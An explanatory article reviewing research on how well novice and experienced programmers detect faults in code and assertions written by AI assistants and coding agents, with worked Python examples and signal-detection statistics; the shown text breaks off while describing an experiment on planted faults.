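# Reviewer expertise and novices' ability to evaluate agent-written code

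## Reviewing code and measuring who does it well

Code review means reading code, and sometimes running it, to decide whether it is correct and fit to accept. On GitHub and similar platforms, a developer submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and another person comments on it, asks for changes or accepts it into the project. The most obvious purpose of review is to catch errors before they reach users, but teams also use it to spread knowledge of the code and bring in newcomers.

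Software increasingly writes the changes that people review. An AI assistant is a chat tool that answers questions or supplies code, which the user then puts into the program. A coding agent carries out a request by editing the files and running the code itself, so the first thing a person sees may be a finished change spread over a dozen files. Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures give an idea of how much there is to check, but they don't measure the share of finished software that agents wrote, because people may have rewritten much of the code afterwards.

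The developer who asks an agent for code is often the only person who reviews it. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled public GitHub projects and found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had no reviewer other than the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. They warn that some of their trends reverse if that developer is counted as an independent reviewer instead of the author. They also used about 3,100 blog posts and forum threads to build a theory that an agent's effect on software depends largely on the expertise of the people reviewing its work. This theory reflects what practitioners believe and still needs testing.

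Studies need to distinguish who detects errors in agent-written code now from who acquires the ability to do so. Comparing senior and junior developers can show who finds more errors today, but not whether people who learn to program with agents will become good reviewers, because most of today's senior developers learned by writing code themselves and later developers may get much less of that practice. To learn that, researchers have to follow learners who work with AI and learners who work without it, then test both groups without AI.

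### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent for a function that returns a product's average rating and ignores any rating the customer has withdrawn. The shop records a withdrawn rating as `None`, Python's marker for an absent value. The agent delivers this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    total = 0
    for r in ratings:
        if r is not None:
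            total += r
    return total / len(ratings)
```

The function passes a simple test, returning 4 for the ratings 4, 5 and 3. For 4, `None` and 5, it returns 3 instead of 4.5, because the loop leaves the withdrawn rating out of the total but the last line still counts it when dividing. If a product has no ratings, the function divides by zero and the program crashes.

To catch this, a reviewer first has to work out the intent from the request, because the code doesn't state it. Here the intent is to average the ratings that still stand. Then the reviewer traces the behaviour, preferably with an awkward input, and compares the result with the intent. It is easy to trace too loosely. A hurried reader will see the check for `None` in the loop and conclude that the function handles withdrawn ratings. The crash on an empty list comes from missing code rather than a wrong line, so a reviewer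 notices it only by asking what should happen to a product nobody has rated.

In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own queues. The changes ranged from two lines to more than 34,000. In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer began by building context, mostly from the pull request's title and description. Reviewers then read small changes from top to bottom and large ones by difficulty or in chunks. In four reviews, the reviewer also ran the code. While reading, the reviewers compared the change with both the solution they expected and the one they would have liked best.

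The reviewers did not always examine code closely. One said that he trusts the automated tests when a pull request is really big. In a pull request that size, he would miss the flaw in the rating function if its only test used the ratings 4, 5 and 3. The sample included no novices, so the study describes how competent reviewers work but doesn't show how much their competence helps.

Agent-written code makes the first of these steps harder. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that reviewers need the rationale of a change more than any other information, and that they get it mainly from the description. When an agent opens the pull request, it may well have written the description too, so the original request is a more reliable record of what somebody wanted.

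In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that people can wrongly believe they understand a change an agent has made. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without help has to understand it first, or the change will usually fail. Someone who accepts an agent's change after it passes the automated tests sees no such failure to alert them to a misunderstanding. Faulty model-written code also tends to look plausible, because language models produce likely continuations. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be more at risk, reasoning that people with little competence tend to overrate their ability. This is a reasonable prediction about novices, but it is based on general psychology rather than measurements of reviewers.

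### How experts and novices read programs

In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) gave a 135-line program to 20 students who had just finished a first programming course and 20 professionals with a median of seven years' experience. Participants studied the program for 15 minutes, then answered questions about it from memory. On questions about the program's overall purpose, the professionals averaged 6.15 points out of 7 and the students 5.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. On questions about how particular pieces of code served the program's goals, the professionals scored 5.2 out of 7 and the students 2.8. The professionals also correctly named an average of 3.7 of 4 moderately complex patterns, such as a sort or a search, while the students named 1.7.

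Soloway and Ehrlich explain this in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* by proposing that experts know "plans", generic program fragments for common tasks, and conventions for combining them. Someone who knows the plan for an average expects the sum and the count to cover the same items, and the last line of the rating function breaks that expectation. Robins, Rountree and Rountree (2003), in *Learning and Teaching Programming*, conclude from the literature that novices mostly lack such plans and read line by line. They also describe an experiment in which experts read differently when a program had an unusual structure, while novices read usual and unusual programs the same way.

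So novices appear to be weak at a skill that review needs, connecting what a piece of code does with what it is for. But Fix and colleagues tested memory and did not ask anyone to find a fault. Experts also miss things. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which experts missed obvious syntax errors that novices consistently noticed, probably because experts skip what they take to be unimportant. Skill at writing programs also may not carry over to reading them. Robins and colleagues quote an earlier review that found "very little correspondence" between the two abilities.

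### Three things that "expertise" can mean

The professionals in the 1993 experiment had more years of experience than the students and were presumably also better programmers. Experience, programming skill and knowledge of the particular program under review are three different things.

Researchers often use years of experience to measure programming skill because they are easy to count, but they can be a poor guide to how well someone programs. Peitek and colleagues asked 37 programmers, from first-year students to people with decades in industry, to work out what up to 32 short pieces of Java code would return, and scored them by correct answers per minute. The correlation between that score and years of programming was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Programmers' ratings of themselves against their peers correlated with the score at 0.59. Among the 26 who worked professionally,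 the correlation was 0.47 for weekly hours spent on code review and 0.06 for weekly hours spent programming. Reviewing may make people better at reading code, or teams may give reviewing to those who already read it well; a single measurement of 26 people is not enough to tell which.

*Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023), however, reviews earlier experiments in which experience often affected how well people understood code, though twelve studies found no effect. The results may differ partly because of who took part. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) cites evidence that years of experience matter among students but not among professionals, and suggests that individual differences probably matter more after the first several years. If so, a comparison of first-year students with working developers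 should show a large gap, while a comparison of developers with five and fifteen years' experience might show none.

A reviewer may also need to know the codebase or the field the software serves. For example, if the shop's older records marked a withdrawn rating with a 0 instead of `None`, even a corrected version of the function would lower the average of every old product. Skill in Python alone wouldn't reveal the problem, but a colleague who had worked on those records might notice it immediately.

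Real reviews contain such knowledge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an agent's pull request that changed some documentation. The reviewer commented that another function was more commonly used for the job, and that function already existed in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests named an existing item outside the change. The true share is likely higher because the method misses many such references. This knowledge may also matter for quality. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) covers studies which found that defects after release were more likely when the reviewers knew the project less well or had done less reviewing. These are correlations in project records, and the explanation may instead be that hard-to-review code went to whoever was free.

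Experiments rarely capture this third kind of expertise. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) covers 63 studies that took experience into account, but only ten of them looked at experience with the specific task. When everyone in an experiment reviews unfamiliar code, senior developers lose a considerable advantage they have at work. Even if such an experiment finds no benefit from experience, senior developers may still review their own team's code better than newcomers do.

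### Measuring detection

A reviewer can err by passing a faulty piece of code or by flagging a correct one as faulty. The detection rate is the share of faulty pieces that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct pieces that the reviewer flags.

Neither accuracy on correct code nor the detection rate tells us much about reviewing ability on its own. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right about every correct item, and one who rejects everything will have a perfect detection rate. Overall accuracy is not much better, because if 90 of 100 items are correct, the reviewer who approves everything scores 90% without finding a fault.

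Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for decisions of this kind, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. A reviewer who flags faulty and correct code at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling faulty code from correct code.

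Response bias is how readily a person calls code faulty, and it is separate from sensitivity (d′). One common index is c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which is positive for people who seldom object and negative for people who object often. The distinction matters when comparing novices with experts, because novices who are told that AI makes mistakes may flag more of everything. Their higher detection rate would make them look like better reviewers, but if their false alarm rate has also risen, d′ may not have changed. Bias still matters in practice. For example, a team reviewing code that handles payments may accept many false alarms to catch one more real fault.

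Two other statistics come up often in this research. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by its odds in another, where the odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Farrag, for instance, found an odds ratio of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in a repository's code files. If 6.5% of comments in one repository pointed outside the change, the model would predict about 8.6% in a repository with ten times as many code files. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Cohen's d is unrelated to d′, despite the similar symbol.

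Researchers need to know which items are faulty to calculate a detection rate. In experiments, they plant faults or choose code that fails a test the participants cannot see, which usually means using short programs in an artificial setting. Researchers who study real projects seldom know where all the faults are, so they count comments, rejections, or defects that surface after release. But a reviewer who leaves few comments may have missed faults or may have had good code to read.

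## Beginners judging model-written code

A reviewer who can't work out what a function does is unlikely to notice that it does the wrong thing. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often beginners understand functions written by a language model. The participants were 32 students at Northeastern University who had finished one introductory Python course and no other computing course. Each student did five tasks, 160 in all.

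The functions came from Code Llama, one of the strongest publicly available models for writing code when the researchers designed the tasks in June 2024. They chose five exercises suited to a first course and eight versions of the function for each, one for every combination of three properties: correct or faulty, commented or uncommented, and complex or simple. They counted a function as complex if it repeated steps, for instance with a loop.

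In the first part of a task, the student read a description of what the function should do, with one worked example, and wrote down the output it should give for three inputs. The student then saw the function and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. In the last part, the student saw the right answers and wrote about what had happened. Zi and colleagues reminded students that the code might contain bugs and that the goal was to find them. The researchers counted a part as a success only if all three predictions were right.

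### One of the tasks

In an exercise called `reverseWords`, the function should take a list of words, spell each one backwards and sort the results alphabetically. Without its comments, one faulty version looks like this:

```python
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    return words
```

The expression `word[::-1]` is Python shorthand for a word spelled backwards. The second and fourth lines are list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. The function reverses each word and sorts the results, but then reverses each word again, which undoes the first step.

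For the input `["cat", "dog", "bee"]`, the correct output according to the description is `["eeb", "god", "tac"]`, but the function returns `["bee", "dog", "cat"]`, the original words sorted by their last letters. A student who gives `["eeb", "god", "tac"]` as both the correct output and the function's actual output has understood the request but missed the fault.

### What the students got right

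Students succeeded with the description in 59.3% of tasks and with the code in 32.5%. In 55 of the 160 tasks, they understood the description but not the code. Students who got the description right then succeeded with the code 42% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got it wrong.

Students did significantly better when the code was correct (p < 0.0001), but the design accounts for some of this. A correct function returns exactly what the description asks for, so a student could succeed by repeating the answers from the first part without reading the code, which wouldn't work with a faulty function. The results for correct code therefore probably overstate how well students read it.

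Complexity and comments had no clear effect. The sample may have been too small to reveal one, and the complexity labels look unreliable, since Zi and colleagues labelled a correct version of `reverseWords` non-complex even though it contains a loop. Students who had programmed before the course got 48% of individual predictions about the code right, compared with 44% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Students who often used AI for coding did no better than the rest.

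The 32.5% success rate is for predicting the code's output. Students never had to accept or reject the code, so the rate doesn't show how often they would detect errors. Half of them described a case where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't predict what it would return. A reviewer in that position can still reject the code, and ten of these 16 students could say exactly where it departed from the description. But one student who noticed a mismatch mistakenly decided that the example in the description was wrong.

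### How beginners reach a wrong judgement

Fourteen students mentioned the style of the code. When Zi and colleagues read the functions that had troubled students, they found mostly short, idiomatic Python, whereas first courses tend to teach explicit loops. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, da Costa and da Costa (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 undergraduates as they predicted the output of programs four to eight lines long. The students took 55% longer with a list comprehension than with an equivalent loop, and their eyes kept returning to the dense line. They also made about 25% more attempts at an answer, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The clearest effect of an unfamiliar style is therefore slower reading. Readers can also misjudge the code if they give up on the line and guess what it does from the function's name, which in `reverseWords`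 would lead them to miss the second reversal.

Reading more slowly helps less with gaps in knowledge. Eighteen students met Python features they didn't know, 13 didn't know a library function, and seven had trouble with basic programming concepts. One had never seen two colons used as they are in `[::-1]`. A reviewer who doesn't know that syntax can't tell that the faulty function reverses the words twice, and may well approve it. Gaps can also lead a reviewer to reject sound code. Another student saw a function that called itself, assumed this was a mistake and predicted an error for every input. Having a function call itself is a standard technique known as recursion.

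Limited English caused trouble at an earlier step, working out what the code was for. The seven students raised without English got 68% of individual predictions about the descriptions right, compared with 88% for those raised only in English and 82% for those raised with English and another language. On the code itself, the three groups scored 42%, 43% and 49%, with no significant difference. A student who takes "reverse each word" to mean "reverse the order of the words" will check the function against the wrong intent, and may then reject a correct version or accept a faulty one. Such misreadings could plausibly lead students to misjudge code, but the code scores don't confirm this, and only seven students were raised without English.

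Only three students said they had gone wrong by assuming that the code worked as described, but the group's answers suggest that the assumption was much more common. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. However, a student who can't decipher a line might also repeat the earlier answer as a best guess, so the count doesn't show whether the cause was misplaced trust or not knowing Python.

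Survey evidence gives some support to the trust explanation. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), programmers with less than about four years' experience reported more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience reported the reverse. Someone who trusts the AI more may well assume they have misread code that looks odd, but the survey measured stated confidence, not mistakes.

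### Warnings, explanations and failing tests

A warning should help beginners who miss faults because they trust the code, and a plain-language explanation should help those who miss them because they can't read Python. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave both to ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, wrote and ran code to analyse a fictional television company's sales data. Participants saw only a description of the code's methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code. Every task included a note that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. Each was paid $8, and the top three earned a $6 bonus.

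Even so, participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws. In one task, the model had to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although marketers know that holidays matter. Nobody objected when the model looked for ways to maximise sales without considering any advertising budget above the past maximum. Participants were more likely to notice an explicit mistake than something missing, and the same difficulty makes the rating function's crash on an empty list easy to overlook.

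Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and split the explanations into steps. Eight of the nine who saw this format for the pricing task noticed the problem, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, though, and the groups were small, so it's unclear which format is better.

Spotting some of the missed flaws required no knowledge of programming or statistics, which suggests that translating code into plain language doesn't remove all the difficulty. Every participant was warned, so the experiment can't show how much the warning helped. Every analysis contained a flaw, so it also can't show how often people would raise false alarms about sound work. Outside an experiment, people may not check at all. In a survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), *From Prompting to Verification*, non-developers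 were the only group to report never checking AI-written code.

A failing test gives a beginner much more information than a general warning. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a first C programming course at the University of Auckland. Students asked GPT-4o-mini for code, and whenever its answer was correct, the platform tried to replace it with a version containing a small planted fault, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. The instructors had warned students to expect mistakes, and the platform showed students when the code failed a test.

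When students chose to edit a planted fault in the first code they received, 92% of attempts led to a working program without another request to the model, compared with 63% for the model's own mistakes. Planted faults were easier to repair partly because the rest of the program was already correct, and the median edit changed only four characters. These students could also run the program repeatedly, whereas Zi and colleagues' students had to predict its output. The high repair rate shows that many beginners can fix a small fault once a test reveals it, but it is only weak evidence of whether they would have noticed the fault unaided.

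### Higher ratings from less experienced programmers

Beginners may also ask a model to explain what is wrong with a program, and then have to judge the explanation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked five programmers with one year's experience and five with three years' to rate 30 such explanations. Participants scored each from 1 to 5 for readability, usefulness, conciseness, relevance and accuracy, without knowing a model had written it. The one-year group gave higher average scores on all five criteria.

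Xu and colleagues attribute this to the critical thinking that comes with experience. There could be a simpler reason, because they used only cases where the model had found the right fault, and they showed participants the corrected program. One program was meant to print the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, but it kept storing the new number in the first position of the list. The model's explanation identified the line and gave the correct replacement. A high score for that explanation is reasonable, and someone with one year's experience may find it more useful than someone who would have spotted the mistake immediately.

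Greater need can explain higher scores for usefulness, and perhaps for readability. It explains higher accuracy scores less well, because whether an explanation is technically correct doesn't depend on who reads it. The three-year group also distinguished more sharply between explanations from open-source and closed-source models, especially on conciseness and relevance, which may indicate finer judgement. But Xu and colleagues had no independent accuracy score to show which group's ratings were closer to the truth, and with five people in each group, one generous rater could shift the average noticeably. A better test would include explanations that attribute the problem to the wrong line and check whether the less experienced group still rated them highly.

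### The missing comparison with experts

Zi and colleagues did not give their tasks to experienced programmers, so their results can't show how much better an expert would do. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) warns against assuming that findings from students apply to professionals. An experienced Python programmer would probably recognise `[::-1]` at once, but might still trust the code too much. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct model-written statements about code, but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

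The tasks were also much smaller than the changes that coding agents now submit. Students read one short function at a time, with a description and an example beside it, and never had to search a project for the relevant code. Current models would rarely fail such exercises, so their mistakes are more likely to appear in longer or less clearly specified work. That could make review harder for beginners than it was in this experiment. But better models may also write code that suits what beginners know, which would lower some of the barriers.

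Pădurean and colleagues' newer study of beginners had no expert group either. In the closest 2026 comparison, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, people with different amounts of professional experience searched for planted faults in the same set of tasks. Those with higher coding proficiency did better, but those with more professional experience did slightly worse.

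## Programmers judging generated assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, on assertions that a language model had written. Working programmers know the Python syntax that stopped many of the beginners, and each assertion was only a line or two of code.

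An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition while the program runs and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. For the average-rating function in the first section, a postcondition could require the result to lie between the lowest and highest ratings that are not `None`. For the ratings 4, `None` and 5, the faulty function returns 3, which is below both 4 and 5, so the program would stop and somebody would notice the fault.

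Some researchers want people to review conditions like this instead of reading all the code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes how models can turn a plain-language request into conditions that a computer can check. One well-chosen condition can replace hundreds of narrower ones, so people have less to read. In one test that Lahiri cites, model-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects. But the approach depends on people noticing when a condition is wrong.

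### Two assertions about one function

Kaufman and colleagues used 26 functions from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that OpenAI wrote for testing models. For each function, they chose one correct and one incorrect assertion from those that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced for *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, by Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023). An assertion was correct if it never failed on a right result. In each of ten tasks, participants saw a function, its description and one assertion, usually with an explanatory comment. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately.

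One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. With clearer variable names, its correct assertion looks like this:

```python
assert (all(x in first and x in second for x in result)
        and result == sorted(set(result)))
```

The first line checks that every element of the result is in both lists. The second checks that the result is sorted and has no repeats. This is the incorrect assertion:

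```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion takes the elements of the first list that are also in the second, sorts them and compares them with the result. The condition at the end doesn't remove repeats, although it looks as if it does, because it counts how often an element occurs in the result, where each element occurs only once. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion compares that with `[1, 1]` and stops the program.

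Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one caught the error. This was the widest gap for any function. The description of `common` includes two worked examples, but neither has a repeated element in the first list, so checking the incorrect assertion against them does not reveal the error.

### Accuracy, confidence and time

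Across all the functions, participants accurately judged 73.9% of correct assertions and 49.0% of incorrect ones. The odds of an accurate judgement were 2.94 times as high for a correct assertion as for an incorrect one. Random guessing would have accurately judged about half of each kind.

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 5, and the averages stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not the participant judged it correctly. Their confidence was therefore poorly calibrated, meaning it didn't match how often they were right. A team couldn't use confidence ratings like these to decide which approvals need a second review.

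Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average to respond, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. Some of the extra time may have come after participants suspected a fault, while they worked out an example to confirm it, so the difference doesn't show that people miss faults because they hurry. Slowing down may not be enough either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, observed 20 people fixing bugs with automated tools and found that they spent more time on incorrect fixes but were still easily misled.

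### What gets through

Participants had a detection rate of 0.49 and, since they rejected 26% of the correct assertions, a false alarm rate of 0.26. The formulas from the first section then give:

d′ = z(0.49) − z(0.26) ≈ −0.03 + 0.64 ≈ 0.6

c = −½ [z(0.49) + z(0.26)] ≈ 0.33

A d′ of 0.6 is low. A reviewer with this sensitivity and no bias would judge only about 62% of assertions correctly. The positive value of c means that participants leaned towards accepting assertions.

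Suppose reviewers with these rates check 1,000 assertions, of which 100 are faulty. They catch 49 of the faulty assertions and accept 51. They also accept about 665 of the 900 correct ones and object to the other 235. Of the 716 assertions they accept, 51 are faulty, so the review reduces the share of faulty assertions from 10% to about 7%.

The share of faulty assertions that remains after review depends heavily on how accurate the model is. Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4's assertions were correct 63% to 77% of the time, depending on the prompt. Even at 77%, about 17% of the accepted assertions would be faulty. *DeCon* (2025) reports a much higher error rate for assertions in tests, with over 62% of those from four models incorrect. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might also catch a smaller share of them, because people who rarely see a fault may stop looking.

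These rates pool answers from very different tasks. Kaufman and colleagues give separate results for five functions, from which d′ can be calculated:

| Function | Incorrect assertion caught | Correct assertion accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10% | 92% | 0.1 |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 18% | 0.0 |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 77% | −0.2 |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 61% | 0.5 |
| `any_int` | 75% | 82% | 1.6 |

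Participants nearly always accepted both assertions for `common` and nearly always rejected both for `match_parens`, so they couldn't tell the two assertions apart for either function. Their high score on the correct `common` assertion is therefore weak evidence of skill, and they didn't lean towards accepting for every function. They did far better on `any_int` than the pooled rates suggest. Each assertion received only about 14 usable answers, so the individual figures are rough. Pooling could also hide a few very good reviewers among many poor ones.

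The incorrect assertions in this experiment all failed on some correct results. An assertion can also be too loose and accept wrong results, as the correct assertion for `common` would if the function always returned an empty list. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that 38 reported weak or missing assertions and only 11 reported overly strict ones, though how often researchers report a problem may not match how often it occurs. Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants how fully each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated at 0.18 with the share of faulty versions of the function that the assertion could catch. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that people can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones, but with a correlation that low, a reviewer would often rate the weaker of two assertions higher.

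### Comments that leave something out

Kaufman and colleagues found that plain-English comments brought no overall improvement, even when the comments described the assertion exactly. People took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none, and were no more accurate. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that comments would help when the logic was hard to read.

Incomplete comments may mislead programmers. For example, one comment on the correct `common` assertion left out the requirement that the elements be unique. With incomplete comments, the odds of an accurate judgement were 0.58 times those with exact comments (p = 0.037). Accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without any comment, and average confidence was higher, at 4.25 instead of 3.99. The drop in accuracy is less certain than the rise in confidence because it comes from one of several comparisons between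 types of comment, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Comments also make people more willing to use a model's code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers try a JavaScript problem alone, then revise their answer while looking at a solution from GPT-4. When the solution had comments, the programmers' final code was significantly closer to it. Expertise, measured by combining years of experience, self-rated skill and familiarity with the topic, had no significant effect on how much they adopted (p = 0.253) and did not change the effect of comments. All of GPT-4's solutions were correct, so adopting them was not a mistake. But if comments have the same effect on faulty code, people will accept more of it without getting better at spotting the faults.

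### How people decided

To find out why some assertions were so much harder than others, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud about the five functions in the table. Each judged five assertions, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 judgements, the programmer started from the description or comment and then checked the code against it.

The programmers used five strategies, often several at once. Some compared the assertion with the description clause by clause or traced how data moved through it. Some tried an example on which the assertion should pass or looked for one on which it would fail. Sometimes they relied on intuition.

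Comparing clauses works well when the fault is a missing requirement. The incorrect assertion for `any_int` didn't check that the numbers were integers, and a programmer could see this by checking each requirement in turn. The method is much weaker for `common`. The description asks for shared elements, sorted and unique, and the incorrect assertion has a part that seems to match each of these requirements. A programmer would see the mismatch only by working through a list with a repeated element.

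Programmers usually looked for a failing example only after they had doubts about an assertion. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed a suspicion they already had. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005) reports a similar habit among software testers, who run about four times as many tests meant to show that a program works as tests that challenge it.

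Intuition was the least reliable strategy. Programmers relied at least partly on it in 12 judgements and got seven wrong, compared with four of the other 38. But people may fall back on intuition when an assertion is too hard to analyse, so the difficulty of the assertions may explain more of the errors than the use of intuition does.

### Accepting plausible code

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the overall tendency to accept. People may trust what a model writes, or it may be harder to show that a condition is wrong than to see that it is right. The second reason would be enough to explain the tendency, because a reviewer usually needs a case where an assertion fails in order to reject it, and someone who looks for one without success will probably accept. *STL* (2023) found signs of the same difficulty in earlier data on people reading formal logic, who had more trouble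 when an example broke the stated rule than when it satisfied it.

People also accept faulty code that looks plausible when they don't know that a machine wrote it. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, gave 40 student developers real bugs from open-source Java projects. Some tasks included a suggested fix that passed all the project's tests but didn't properly repair the bug. These fixes came from automated repair tools, not coding agents, and the students didn't know whether a person or a program had written them. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee a correct fix.

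Students submitted a fix that passed the tests but was wrong in 27 of the 40 tasks with a misleading suggestion, compared with only six of the 40 tasks without a suggestion. They rated the quality of the misleading suggestions 6.05 out of 10 on average, and that of correct suggestions from the same tools 8.75, so some of them seem to have sensed a problem and submitted the fix anyway. They had about 30 minutes for each bug and may have thought a doubtful fix was better than none. Reviewers at work face similar pressure, which better fault-finding skills wouldn't remove.

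### Whether experience helped

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. If this holds for review in general, senior developers will not catch more faults in an agent's code than junior ones. But the finding comes from an exploratory analysis, which the paper reports in one short paragraph without an effect size or margin of error.

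One possible explanation is that experience really doesn't help with this task. Few programmers regularly read dense logical conditions. Nine of the ten participants who thought aloud had more than five years' experience, but only one had written a lot of assertions. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that researchers in fields such as robotics and formal methods made errors similar to those of learners when reading linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. If this explanation is right, the result is little evidence about ordinary code review, where experienced developers can also use what they know of the codebase. However, people with more practice in writing assertions should then do better, and Kaufman and colleagues saw no sign of that either.

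The sample may also have been too narrow to reveal a relationship between experience and accuracy that exists among programmers generally. Most participants had between one and ten years' experience, their average age was 27, and all of them could read Python. None were beginners like the students who had finished a single course, and probably few had decades of practice. If experience and accuracy had a correlation of 0.4 among all programmers, a sample with half the usual spread of experience would show a correlation of only about 0.2. Years of experience may also be the wrong measure, since proficiency helped in the next section's planted-fault experiment but years did not. Kaufman and colleagues considered Python expertise, but most participants rated themselves as at least moderately proficient, so that range was narrow too.

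Even within that range, the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference. It produced 719 usable answers. Splitting the participants into a less and a more experienced half would leave about 180 judgements of incorrect assertions in each. With detection rates near 50%, the halves would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the more experienced half truly caught 54% and the other half 44%, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The real chance of missing it is probably higher, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A statistical model that uses each person's exact experience can detect a difference somewhat more reliably than this split, but the small number of answers still limits it.

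A gap of that size would matter in practice, because the experienced reviewers would let through 46 of every 100 faulty assertions instead of 56. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a gap of 5 or 10 points. To show that experience makes no practical difference, researchers would need a margin of error small enough to rule out any gap that matters.

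Eladawy and colleagues also found that more experienced students were no better at recognising the misleading fixes and no more likely to submit a correct one. This adds some support, but less than a fully independent replication would, because the two experiments share an author and have similar weaknesses. All 40 participants were students at one university, with a median of six years' programming but less than two years of Java, the language of the task. Together, the two experiments make a very large advantage for experienced programmers unlikely on short, unfamiliar tasks, at least among people who already program competently. A moderate advantage is still possible. The experiments are also a weak test of Spinellis's prediction that juniors are more at risk, because they included few people at the very start of their training.

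## Finding planted faults in self-written, generated and unfamiliar code

A developer reviewing an agent's code didn't write it, and a colleague reviewing it later may never have seen it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig measured how much this affects the ability to find faults. Their 35 participants searched for planted faults in three short Java programs: one they had written themselves, one they had produced with an AI assistant and one they had never seen. The participants ranged from undergraduates to professional developers, so the experiment was also more likely than the assertion study to show whether experience or skill helps.

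### How the experiment worked

Each of the three tasks required a single method, the Java term for a function. One method removed a line break from the end of a text, one turned a percentage into a grade, and one calculated an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with the assistant, and only read the description of the third.

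The assistant was a chat tool running Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model that the researchers hosted themselves. They switched off its step-by-step reasoning to make it answer faster. It was much weaker than current models. When they gave it only the description of the grade task, its first answer was wrong in all ten attempts.

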